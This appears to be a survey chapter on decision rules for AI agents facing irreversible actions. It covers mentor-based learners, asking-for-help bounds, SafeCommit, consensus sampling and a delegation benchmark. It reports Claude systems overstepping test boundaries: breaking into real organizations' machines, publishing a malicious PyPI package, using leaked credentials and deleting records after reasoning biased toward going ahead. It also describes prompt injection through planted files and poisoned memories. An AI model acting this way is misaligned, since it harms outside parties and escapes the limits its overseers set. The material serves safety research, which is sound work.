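$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge1}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,I_{m,k}\Big\}.$$

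I_{m,k} is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring. The constant η sets how readily Mentee asks for mentoring. The weights add up to 1, so β can't exceed 1. The formula covers mentoring of every length because some facts show up only after a long sequence of actions. It includes estimates from earlier steps so that Mentee tends to finish a long spell of mentoring that looked informative at the start.

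Suppose Mentee's initial beliefs include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, its initial uncertainty is finite, and its planning horizon is limited. Then the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero, because it has only a finite amount to learn. In the long run, Mentee also does at least as well as the mentor, because by then it correctly predicts how much reward the mentor's policy would earn and would notice if its own policy were earning less.

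Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start usually gave a reward of 1. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, while handing over control on about 7% of steps. The test was small, and its mentor could see every danger, which a colleague overseeing an agent on a shared drive may not be able to do.

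Letting the mentor veto dangerous actions would interfere less with the agent's work. Cohen and colleagues agree that a veto is better if the mentor can recognize danger as it arises. But they think that in a complex environment, a mentor may avoid some disastrous sequences of actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and may be unable to recognize them as dangerous.

Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and the rest of its behavior has no safety guarantee. It could generalize wrongly from what it has learned and end up in a disaster while pursuing reward. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) aims to prevent this with an agent related to the pessimistic agent mentioned earlier. This agent also explores only through mentors, and the probability that it starts a period of mentoring falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million.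 The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that it could also receive −L, where L is large. Once it has been getting high rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If the value it expects falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger this.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes an event that a short program could recognize unless a mentor has caused it first. The protection is broad because it covers good surprises as well as bad ones, but this also prevents the agent from achieving some useful things that its mentors couldn't. The agent might still build a successor that lacks this restriction. It is also a mathematical ideal that no computer could run.

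### How often the agent has to ask

A mentor's time is limited, so the number of questions matters. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that meets a new input at each of T steps and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff μ of an action is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all T steps. The agent never observes the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T steps minus its own.

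The agent needs some way to apply old answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any other input x′,

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

So an answer about a similar input is nearly as good as an answer about this one.

This assumption isn't enough. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, then in the worst case the agent's regret approaches 1, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent can't learn anything about one section from an answer about another. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and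 it guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can eventually ask only rarely if the mentor's policy is learnable, meaning roughly that it belongs to a known class of policies that can't produce arbitrary patterns of actions. On the shared drive, a colleague's rule might be to delete whatever nobody has opened for some number of months. The agent could estimate that number fairly well from a few dozen answers. But if each decision depends on facts unique to that folder, past answers don't help predict the next one.

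For learnable policies, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm with two parts. To limit the number of mistakes, the agent scores each candidate policy and mostly follows those that have matched the mentor's answers, occasionally asking the mentor at random to update the scores. To limit the harm from any one mistake, the agent also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input on which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. As T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks fall to zero.

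In that setting, regret compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs, so it leaves out the harm from a mistake that leads the agent into worse situations later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to cases where regret includes this harm, the agent's actions affect what it faces next, and there are no resets. The paper illustrates the danger with a problem called Heaven or Hell, where one of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent without help can only guess between them. Regret here compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but makes their own choices, so if the agent ends up in Hell while the mentor reaches Heaven, its regret grows at every later step.

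They prove that the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both still go to zero. Because the agent never sees the payoffs, the earlier guarantee holds for every permitted payoff function at once. The proof relies on this to choose payoffs that measure how far the agent drifts from the states the mentor would have reached. An agent that stays close to those states and mostly takes the mentor's actions there also earns close to the mentor's reward.

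The questions become rare very slowly. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on questions grows in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Leaving out constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions if n is 1, but about 534,000 if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and suggest that starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

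Both papers assume a mentor who answers every question immediately and follows one fixed policy from a class that the agent knows. They also assume that the mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. The mentor can be mediocre, but the agent is only guaranteed to do almost as well as the mentor. If the mentor would eventually delete something vital, the agent may too. Plaut and colleagues therefore want a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have none. The agent must also measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is, which is an unsolved problem in machine learning.

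A colleague who shares a drive with the agent may take a week to reply, or give a different answer on Friday than on Monday. Asking is still one of the safer ways to gather information, because the agent learns what to do without experimenting. But asking can be risky in other ways, and so can reading a file.

### Text that changes the agent's behavior

Anyone who can save a file in the folder can include instructions in it, and a language-model agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from the person it works for. Good's proof assumes that the agent still chooses the best action by its original standards after the probe. If the probe can change what the agent is trying to do, that assumption fails, and more information can lead to a much worse outcome.

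The possible loss then depends far more on the agent's permissions than on the folder. Suppose someone who took control of the agent could use its access to cause a loss of 10,000. At q = 0.10, inspecting the folder is worthwhile only if the chance of such a takeover is below 0.009%. The agent can't estimate that chance from ordinary folders, because it depends on whether somebody has planted something in this one.

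It is safer to have a separate program read the folder. That program has no permission to change or send anything, and can return only "disposable" or "shared". Planted text can then at most cause a wrong answer, and the agent can limit the loss from a false "disposable" by moving the folder to the recoverable bin instead of deleting it.

### A probe that is harmless only if the agent is right

Some probes are harmless under one hypothesis and very harmful under another. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Anthropic's Claude AI systems broke into real organizations' computers during security tests. Anthropic had already described the first three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each test, Claude had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine in a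 fictional scenario. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

An unreleased research system came closest to checking before it acted. Its target machine shut down automatically partway through the exercise, and while looking for it the system reached the public internet. It then ran many tests to find out whether this internet was real, all of them harmless either way. It found genuine security certificates, but also some replies that seemed impossibly fast, and it concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. On that basis it scanned the network around its old target and broke into machines that belonged to unrelated organizations, mistaking them for other contestants' practice targets. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company.

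Breaking in was itself a way of looking for the secret text, and it would have hurt nobody inside a replica. Suppose such a probe gains 1 in a simulation and loses 100 on the real internet. It is then worthwhile only if the probability that everything is simulated is above 99%. Researchers paused a copy of a run by another system, Claude Mythos 5, and asked it for the probability that its target was real. It answered 5%, then lowered the figure to 1–2% or less when they asked why it was going ahead anyway. At 5%, the probe in this example would be worth about −4, and even at 1% its value would be slightly negative.

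Claude Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, expecting a simulated user to install it, but fifteen real machines installed it. Anthropic believes the machines belonged to security firms that scan new packages. The model used credentials leaked by one firm's machine to get into that firm's database.

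More evidence would not necessarily have prevented this. Anthropic showed fresh copies of each system the same evidence one piece at a time. The copies of Claude Mythos 5 judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the system had clearly described only about 1% as real. For the research system's period of testing, the copies judged 66% to be real, and the system had clearly described 31% that way. When Anthropic replayed that period, the research system concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. Both systems had a task to finish and could continue only if they read the evidence as simulated. Good's theorem doesn't cover an agent that misreads its evidence, as with the unmarked clock, and here the errors consistently favored going ahead.

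Stronger hints also did little to keep Claude Mythos 5 inside its test area. Adding signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the package, raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test area about 45% of the time. When a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by that route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time if it had taken three turns since.

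The research system responded much better to having an acceptable way to stop. In the replays, Anthropic told it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. It then gave up within four turns every time when replayed from the point where its target had shut down, but within ten turns only 40% of the time when replayed from its later deliberation about whether the internet was real. So an agent may need to have stopping as a default early on, before it has built up a case for continuing.

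Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the network could reach it. It almost never questioned this assumption, and it downloaded user data and deleted records. It needed to check whether it had permission, and asking the people running the test would have settled that.

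Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures in which Claude had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It now thinks biased reasoning and recklessness were also to blame. The replays are imperfect evidence, since they start in the middle of a run and other AI systems graded most of the results. But a faulty connection can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

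### Knowledge that does harm

A probe can go as planned, return a correct answer and still cause harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The clearest cases are specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be hazardous without any details, and so can drawing attention to information that is already available.

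If the folder contains patient records, an agent that opens them may copy the contents into its logs, where people with no right to see the records can read them. If the agent writes to the whole company to ask who owns a folder called "Layoffs, spring", it gives away the secret. A deleted file can be restored from a backup, but disclosure can't be undone, because people still know what they read after an administrator erases the log entry.

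The harm also falls mainly under the hypothesis that makes the inspection valuable. If the folder is disposable, hardly anyone minds who reads it. Suppose opening it adds a privacy loss of 2 if it holds shared results and nothing otherwise. Inspecting is then worth 12q − 2.1, which is −0.9 at q = 0.10. The models that assign the most value to protecting the folder are now the ones that count against inspecting it. The agent can often learn enough from the folder's owner, its access permissions and the date somebody last opened it, without reading the contents.

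### Limiting the harm under every model

People sometimes judge whether a test is safe by what they expect it to show. Someone who is fairly sure a wire is dead could confirm it by touching the wire, but this is safe only if they are right. A voltage tester gives the same information and is safe either way. The research system's certificate checks were also safe either way, but its break-ins were safe only if it was right.

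So a probe's harm has to stay within a limit under every model, including the models that the probe is meant to rule out. Let D(h) be the expected harm that the probe itself causes if hypothesis h is true, and let B be the most that the designers will accept. The requirement is

$$\sum_h p(h)\,D(h)\le B\quad\text{for every model } p \text{ in the plausible set.}$$

The simplest way to meet this requirement is to keep D(h) below B under every hypothesis. Any average of those values is then also below B, so the agent doesn't have to know which models belong in the set. It still has to think of the relevant hypotheses, but limiting its permissions helps with those it misses. For example, a file reader without write access can't damage the drive, whatever the folder contains. As with other small losses, the designers also need to limit the total harm from many probes.

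Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, analyze a version of this problem for an agent with no mentor. In each round, the agent either does nothing, for a reward of 0, or follows a policy that works well in familiar conditions. The policy can gain at most 1, but its losses have no limit. Liaw and Plaut assume that its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from familiar conditions, so at distance d it can't lose more than Ld. If L is 2 and the designers accept an expected loss of up to 10 from one trial, the agent can experiment up to a distance of 5. If its models disagree about L, it has to use the highest value.

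An agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the input, can have an infinite expected loss. An agent that sees only very unfamiliar inputs has no safe way to learn. The policy might gain 1 every time or lose a huge amount once, and the agent can't find out which by doing nothing. For cases between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that experiments only within a trusted region and stops wherever the results show that the policy does harm. Its average regret goes to zero when the inputs keep coming from the same source.

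Safe probes are often less informative, and the agent may have to combine several. The scan of file names in the earlier example was right 90% of the time, so at q = 0.10 it was useless on its own. Suppose the agent also checks the folder's access dates and its owner's status, that each check is right 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If all three indicate "disposable", the lowest q in the agent's set rises from 0.10 to about 0.99, and deletion is then justified under every model. If each check reduces the payoff by 0.1, this plan is worth about 0.34 under the most skeptical model and 6.6 under the most optimistic. Unlike the risky inspection, it beats doing nothing under every model. If one mistake could make all three checks wrong, such as a backup program that resets the dates and the owner's name, the agent would have much less evidence than it seemed to.

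## Decision rules that combine acting, probing and falling back

A person can work out that three easy checks followed by a deletion are a good plan for one folder, but an agent needs a general procedure for deciding at every step whether to act, look further or stop. Cohen and Marcus Hutter's pessimistic agent, from 2020, is a theoretical design for a reinforcement learner with a mentor. SafeCommit, from August 2026, is a software layer that checks a language-model agent's actions before they take effect. Both are specific enough to try on the folder.

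### The pessimistic agent

The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis about its environment and updates these probabilities as it observes more. (Cohen and Hutter call the hypotheses "world-models".) At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps them, in that order, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share β, such as 95%.
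2. It applies the worst-case rule to the kept hypotheses. If M is the kept set and V is the expected future reward from plan π under hypothesis ν, the chosen plan achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in M}\;V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

3. It draws one hypothesis and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to their current probabilities, and works out what the mentor would earn if both were right. If this exceeds the value from step 2 by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action.
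4. The mentor also chooses if the value from step 2 is zero, the lowest possible reward. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

Suppose the agent is 95% sure overall that the folder is disposable. With β at 0.90, it keeps only that hypothesis and deletes the folder at once. With β at 0.99, it also keeps the hypothesis that the folder holds shared results. The lowest payoffs are then −100 for deletion, −2 for the bin, −0.1 for inspection, and 0 for waiting or doing nothing. The agent's own plan never includes inspection, because the effort would be wasted if the folder held shared results.

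The agent will probably turn to the mentor, though. If it expects the mentor to open the folder and then decide, 95% of its random draws give the mentor a payoff of 9.9, and the agent hands over to the mentor unless the random margin is larger than 9.9.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability that it hands over to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. However high β is, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

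### Events without precedent

The main safety result is about any event E that has not happened yet, such as somebody wiping the company's backups. The proof compares the true hypothesis with another that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

1. Until E happens, no evidence can favor the truth over the twin, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed.
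2. The true hypothesis is unlikely to lose most of its probability. The chance that it ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the twin therefore almost certainly stays in the kept set.
4. Under the twin, any plan that immediately causes E is worth zero. The agent prefers some other plan or, if every plan has a lowest value of zero, hands over to the mentor.

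Let w be the twin's starting probability. The chance that the agent, and not the mentor, is ever the first to cause E is then at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w}.$$

If w is 1 in 10,000, a β of 0.99 guarantees nothing, and keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first. This should raise the probability of the true hypothesis, and the twin's along with it.

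The designers only need an upper limit on how much computation it takes to detect E, because the agent's hypotheses must include the twin. They don't have to define E or be able to recognize it. In an online post about the design, Cohen gives the example of the event that everyone is probably about to die.

The theorem covers only actions that cause E immediately. "Taking an action that will probably lead to E" is also an event, but it may be much harder to compute, in which case the agent's hypotheses may leave it out. The protection also ends once E has happened. If the mentor wrongly deletes one shared folder, the theorem no longer guarantees protection against the agent deleting another.

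### How large the share should be

A higher β makes the agent safer but less willing to act. Cohen expects a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it starts acting, and says it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. One reader of the post commented that such an agent would not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances.

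Cohen and Hutter still expect an agent with β at 99% to exploit any pattern that its evidence makes 99% certain, and they think people overlook many such patterns. Cohen also suspects that a much lower β would be enough to prevent some disasters. For example, suppose an agent can't tell whether its rewards depend on its operators' satisfaction or on what somebody types on a particular keyboard. If it keeps both hypotheses, seizing the keyboard has a low worst-case value, because the operators would be unhappy.

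Bengio and colleagues tested a similar trade-off in a small simulation. For up to 25 steps, an agent chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards. Any reward above a threshold set off an explosion that ended the episode. A guardrail rejected an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gave it too high a chance of causing an explosion.

Across 10,000 episodes, a guardrail that used a wide set of theories rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With a narrow set, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. With a medium-sized set, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that averaged the theories' forecasts. The test used only one artificial problem, but it suggests that a moderate setting may add little to averaging. Bengio and colleagues propose a mentor as a remedy for overcaution,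 as Cohen and Hutter had.

### What later work changed

Plaut and colleagues object that Cohen and Hutter compare the agent with its mentor only from the state the agent has already reached. The guarantee about rewards therefore still holds after the agent makes an irreversible mistake, such as entering Hell in the Heaven or Hell problem. Only the result about unprecedented events limits such mistakes.

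Ebtekar and Cohen consider the 2020 agent needlessly complicated and note that the proof gives no rate at which it catches up with the mentor. Their Golden Handcuffs agent is cautious because a reward of −L is possible, so it can maximize its ordinary expected reward without searching for a worst case. The safety guarantee no longer depends on the prior probability of the true environment, and it weakens gradually as an event recurs. If L is large enough, the agent won't cause the second or third occurrence either. However, the required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that recognizes the event.

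They also bound the expected number of steps on which the agent hands over for safety. If γ is the discount factor and w is now the starting probability of the true environment, the bound is

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}.$$

With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 0.001, this bound is about 690,000 steps. The actual number could be far lower, but the bound is too high to reassure a mentor who has little time.

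*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a pessimistic agent that imitates a trusted demonstrator. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks for help the rest of the time. If one model gives deletion 60% and inspection 40%, and another gives them 20% and 80%, the agent deletes with probability 20%, inspects with probability 40%, and asks for help with the remaining 40%. The paper acknowledges that people may have to stay available to answer, which could be a significant drawback.

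### SafeCommit

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) considers an agent whose stored memories may be out of date, contradictory or planted by an attacker. In one example, one memory indicates that a folder is temporary, and another gives the address to notify after cleaning it up. The agent considers three hypotheses, called "worlds": both memories are right, the folder now holds shared results, or the address is wrong.

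The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent lists possible worlds, removes any that contradict hard evidence, and scores the rest by how badly they fit its memories, tool outputs and policies.
2. It drops every world with a score above a threshold. To set the threshold, the designers take past cases where they know the truth and choose a value that the true world's score exceeds in at most a share α of cases, such as 5%. If new cases resemble the old ones, the true world survives at least 95% of the time.
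3. For each action a, it finds the set of retained worlds in which the action would be unsafe. With W as the retained worlds, this set is

$$U(a)=\{\omega\in W:\ a\text{ is unsafe in }\omega\}.$$

If U(a) is empty, the agent has a certificate for a. It takes the certified action with the best balance of reward and possible side effects.
4. If it has no certificate for any action, it runs the highest-scoring probe and starts again.
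5. If the best probe scores too low, or the probe budget has run out, it falls back. It can defer until more evidence arrives, escalate to someone with the authority to decide, or abstain.

The agent can treat two worlds as one if they agree on which actions are safe, so it doesn't have to describe every detail of the drive. The score of a probe p is

$$\Phi(p)=\frac{\max_a\,\Delta(a,p)}{c(p)+\epsilon}.$$

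Here Δ(a, p) is the expected reduction in the weight of the worlds that block action a, c(p) measures the resources the probe uses, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the three worlds are equally likely, with a weight of 1 each, and only the second blocks deletion. Checking who owns the folder has a two-thirds chance of ruling that world out, so Δ is 2/3, and if c is 0.1, the probe scores about 6.7. Asking the user "are you sure?" scores 0 if the user doesn't know what is in the folder, even if c is close to 0.

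An agent with a certificate can act unsafely only if the true world is missing from the retained set. Let m be the probability that the true world was never on the list. Then

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe action})\;\le\;m+(1-m)\,\alpha\;\le\;m+\alpha.$$

Akewar and Ranjan keep the two terms separate because each needs a different remedy. More past cases can improve the threshold, but even a better threshold can only keep worlds that have already been proposed.

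If the designers class a loss of 2 as safe in the original folder example, moving the folder to the bin is safe in both worlds. A SafeCommit agent then has a certificate and bins the folder immediately. It never considers inspecting, although inspection is worth at least 0.95 more under every model in its set. SafeCommit looks for more evidence only when it can't yet act safely, so it misses cases where more evidence would lead to a better action.

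### The simulation

Akewar and Ranjan tested SafeCommit in a simulator with no language model. Each episode had three possible actions and between three and six worlds, one of them true. The misleading evidence came from stale, conflicting or poisoned memories, or from changed permissions. The agent could use up to two probes, each revealing whether a particular world was true. They ran the test ten times, using 2,000 episodes to set the threshold and another 4,000 to measure results. In the main test, α was 5% and the list always included the true world.

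| Method | Unsafe actions | Task success | Fallback | Probes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-fitting world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Check one retained world at random, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
| Abstain if the evidence conflicts | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 0 |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

With probes, SafeCommit no longer had to fall back, and its rate of unsafe actions barely changed. A single probe raised task success to 95.1%. Checking one world at random raised it about as much, so most of that gain came from being able to check at all. Choosing the probe carefully mainly improved safety, cutting unsafe actions roughly in half overall and from 8.2% to 1.2% when memories conflicted.

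The unsafe rates of 2.5% without probes and 2.6% with them are shares of all episodes, including those in which the agent didn't act. Without probes, the agent acted in only 47.2% of episodes, so about 5.3% of its actions were unsafe, compared with 2.6% when it used probes and acted in every episode. An agent can therefore meet the guarantee partly by acting less often.

In an appendix, Akewar and Ranjan sometimes left the true world off the list. When it was missing in 2%, 5% and 10.1% of episodes, the unsafe rate rose to 3.9%, 6.2% and 10.1%. These rates are within the bound, but they imply that roughly three in four episodes with a missing true world ended in an unsafe action. The agent never fell back in these runs. Its probes eliminated wrong worlds until the remaining wrong worlds agreed, which gave it a certificate.

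The simulator's probes were always correct and harmless, and only their number was counted against the agent, so caution had little downside. Lowering α to 1% cut unsafe actions to 0.6% and raised task success to 99.4%, while adding 0.13 probes per episode. Real probes can be slow or misleading. If a faulty probe rules out the true world 10% of the time, the bound rises by up to 10 percentage points, just as it does when the true world is missing from the list.

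SafeCommit also runs its probes without a certificate. The designers are supposed to offer only probes with few side effects, but the score assigns each probe a single cost, regardless of which world is the true one. A break-in that is harmless in a simulation and disastrous on the real internet could get a high score if the agent thought it was probably in a simulation. Requiring a certificate for probes would fix this, at least for dangers that appear in some retained world.

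The simulator counted every safe action as a success, so it has no actions that, like the bin, are safe but worse than the alternatives. Akewar and Ranjan describe the simulation as a check of the mechanism and don't expect deployed agents to produce the same figures.

The guarantee also covers only one decision. If each decision has a 2.6% chance of being unsafe and the decisions are independent, an agent that makes 100 of them has a 93% chance of at least one unsafe action. Designers could limit the total risk to 5% by setting α to 0.05% for each decision, but they would then need at least 1,999 past cases with known answers to set the threshold.

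### Rules that only abstain

A simpler rule stops when opinions differ and makes no attempt to resolve the difference. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose such a rule for a group of k AI systems. At least s of them are safe, but nobody knows which. In each round, the algorithm picks a system at random, draws an answer y from it, and accepts the answer with probability

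$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities of } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities of } y}.$$

The algorithm abstains if it has accepted no answer after R rounds. It usually rejects an answer that only one system would give. However "unsafe" is defined, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the s safest systems. The chance of abstaining is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the chance of accepting an answer in one round.

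Suppose three systems would delete a folder with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 10%, and would otherwise leave it alone. If s is 2, the two lowest probabilities average 45% for deleting it and 15% for leaving it, so Z is 60%. The algorithm abstains 40% of the time after one round and 6.4% after three.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on three image generators, one of which embedded a hidden credit card number in its pictures. Across 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained 37% of the time with one round and never with four. With so few prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. The researchers had also deliberately made the hidden numbers easy to catch.

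More rounds reduce abstention only by allowing more risk, because each round consults the same systems with the same information. An agent that retries whenever the algorithm abstains is in effect raising R. SafeCommit's probes gather new evidence, which let them eliminate fallback in the simulation with almost the same rate of unsafe actions. However, consensus sampling needs no list of worlds or definition of safety, so it can block harms that nobody could detect by looking at the output.

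Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts, in which case the algorithm would nearly always abstain. It is better suited to yes-or-no decisions. The researchers leave open how to extend it to agents that act over many steps.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects to consensus sampling's frequent abstention and removes it. After R rejections, its algorithm shortlists the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance and returns the one that the most confident systems rate as most likely. In its experiments, the paper reports safer and more useful results than with consensus sampling.

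The algorithm's risk bound treats the chance of reaching this last stage as negligible, but if Z is 1%, the algorithm reaches it after five rounds 95% of the time. A system that hides messages also tends to give its own outputs unusually high probabilities, which the last stage searches for. An algorithm that always answers seems a poor choice for an agent about to do something irreversible.

### Probes as candidates and as defaults

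The pessimistic agent compares an intermediate action, such as inspecting the folder, with deleting the folder and leaving it alone, and it rejects inspection over a fee of 0.1. Handing over to the mentor usually has to beat the agent's own plan by a margin, and becomes the default only when every plan has a lowest value of zero. In SafeCommit, probing is the default whenever the agent has no certificate. A probe doesn't have to beat doing nothing in every world, so a small fee in one world can't block it. Consensus sampling has no intermediate action, and its default is to give no answer.

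| Design | Hypotheses it consults | When it acts | What it does otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | The most probable, up to a share β of its belief | Its best worst-case plan is above zero and the mentor doesn't look better | Hands over to the mentor |
| SafeCommit | Those that pass a threshold set on past cases | An action is safe in every retained world | Probes, then defers, escalates or abstains |
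| Consensus sampling | None, only the systems' output probabilities | The algorithm accepts an answer within R rounds | Abstains |

The share β depends on the agent's own beliefs, so it is only as reliable as they are. An agent that wrongly gives "disposable" a probability of 99.9% keeps only that hypothesis when β is 0.99. SafeCommit sets its threshold from past cases, which can reveal such overconfidence, but this helps only if new cases resemble the old ones. Someone who plants false memories has a strong reason to make the new cases different.

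### When the true hypothesis is missing

Cohen and Hutter's guarantees require the agent to give the true hypothesis a positive probability at the start. This is a mild assumption if the agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, but the calculations then become intractable. A practical agent will have a much shorter list of hypotheses, and its designers can't use the cases that they set a threshold with to estimate how often the truth is missing from the list. They would have to audit the lists separately.

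The twin hypothesis can partly replace a longer list because it covers dangers that nobody has thought of. It assumes only that something terrible follows the first time E happens, without specifying what. SafeCommit has no equivalent. It could include a world in which some unknown problem makes every irreversible action unsafe, but no probe could ever rule that world out, so the agent would never get a certificate for anything irreversible.

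A narrower version might work, in which the designers include the unknown problem only for actions without a precedent on that drive. The agent could then carry out routine deletions and escalate unfamiliar ones to a person. It would give up some harmless new actions, as the Golden Handcuffs agent does.

The agent would also need a good way to recognize what is new. In the September accident, a record that described the action only as "rebuild the test environment" would probably have shown many precedents, even though the junctions leading out of the folder were unfamiliar.

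## How language-model agents choose between acting, checking and asking

The pessimistic agent and SafeCommit both follow a written rule for when to look further. Most language-model agents have no such rule, and their training, instructions and tool outputs determine the next step. To find out how such an agent treats a doubtful deletion, researchers have to set up many similar cases and count how often it acts, checks or asks.

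### Which features change the decision

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten language models on 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Asking for permission and requesting a fact are separate options because an agent may know everything about a file and still lack permission to delete it.

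The scenarios include 48 matched pairs, each designed to differ in a single feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. In one version, the agent would move a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. In the other, it would delete the thumbnail permanently. Each model judged every scenario five times. The table shows how the share of trials in which a model chose to act differed between the two versions, as a range across the ten models.

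| Change within the pair | Change in how often the model acts |
|---|---|
| The user asked for something narrower | −78 to −100 points |
| A mistake would be more costly | 0 to −65 points |
| Nobody can undo the action | −17 to −63 points |
| Other people will see the result | +2 to −17 points |

Every model acted less often when the action was irreversible, so models already treat reversibility as a reason to go ahead. The figures are rough, though, because each feature had only 12 pairs, and 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those 13 pairs, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 41.7 points to 12.0, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 100.

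Models almost never took an action that the user hadn't requested. In 8 of the 12 scenarios where the action was unrequested, at least two of the three computer-science students who labeled the scenarios would have acted. The models' strictness prevents overreach, but it could also keep an agent from taking a harmless intermediate step the user didn't mention, such as copying a folder before deleting it.

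Scoring only agreement with the students would miss much of this. Pochampally showed this with a simple keyword rule. An agent following the rule requests information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact. Otherwise, it asks permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and acts if none does. The rule matched the students' majority label on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models, whose scores ran from 50.6% to 73.4%. Pochampally chose the words after seeing the benchmark, which gave the rule an unfair advantage. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded in the intended direction in 22 to 34 of them. Of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, yet its rate of acting didn't change in any of the 12 pairs on stakes.

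The students are also an uncertain standard, since each agreed with the other two on only 74% to 80% of scenarios. The best models already agree with the students almost as often as another student would. The models differed most in how often they acted when the students would have stopped, from 20% to 59% of such cases.

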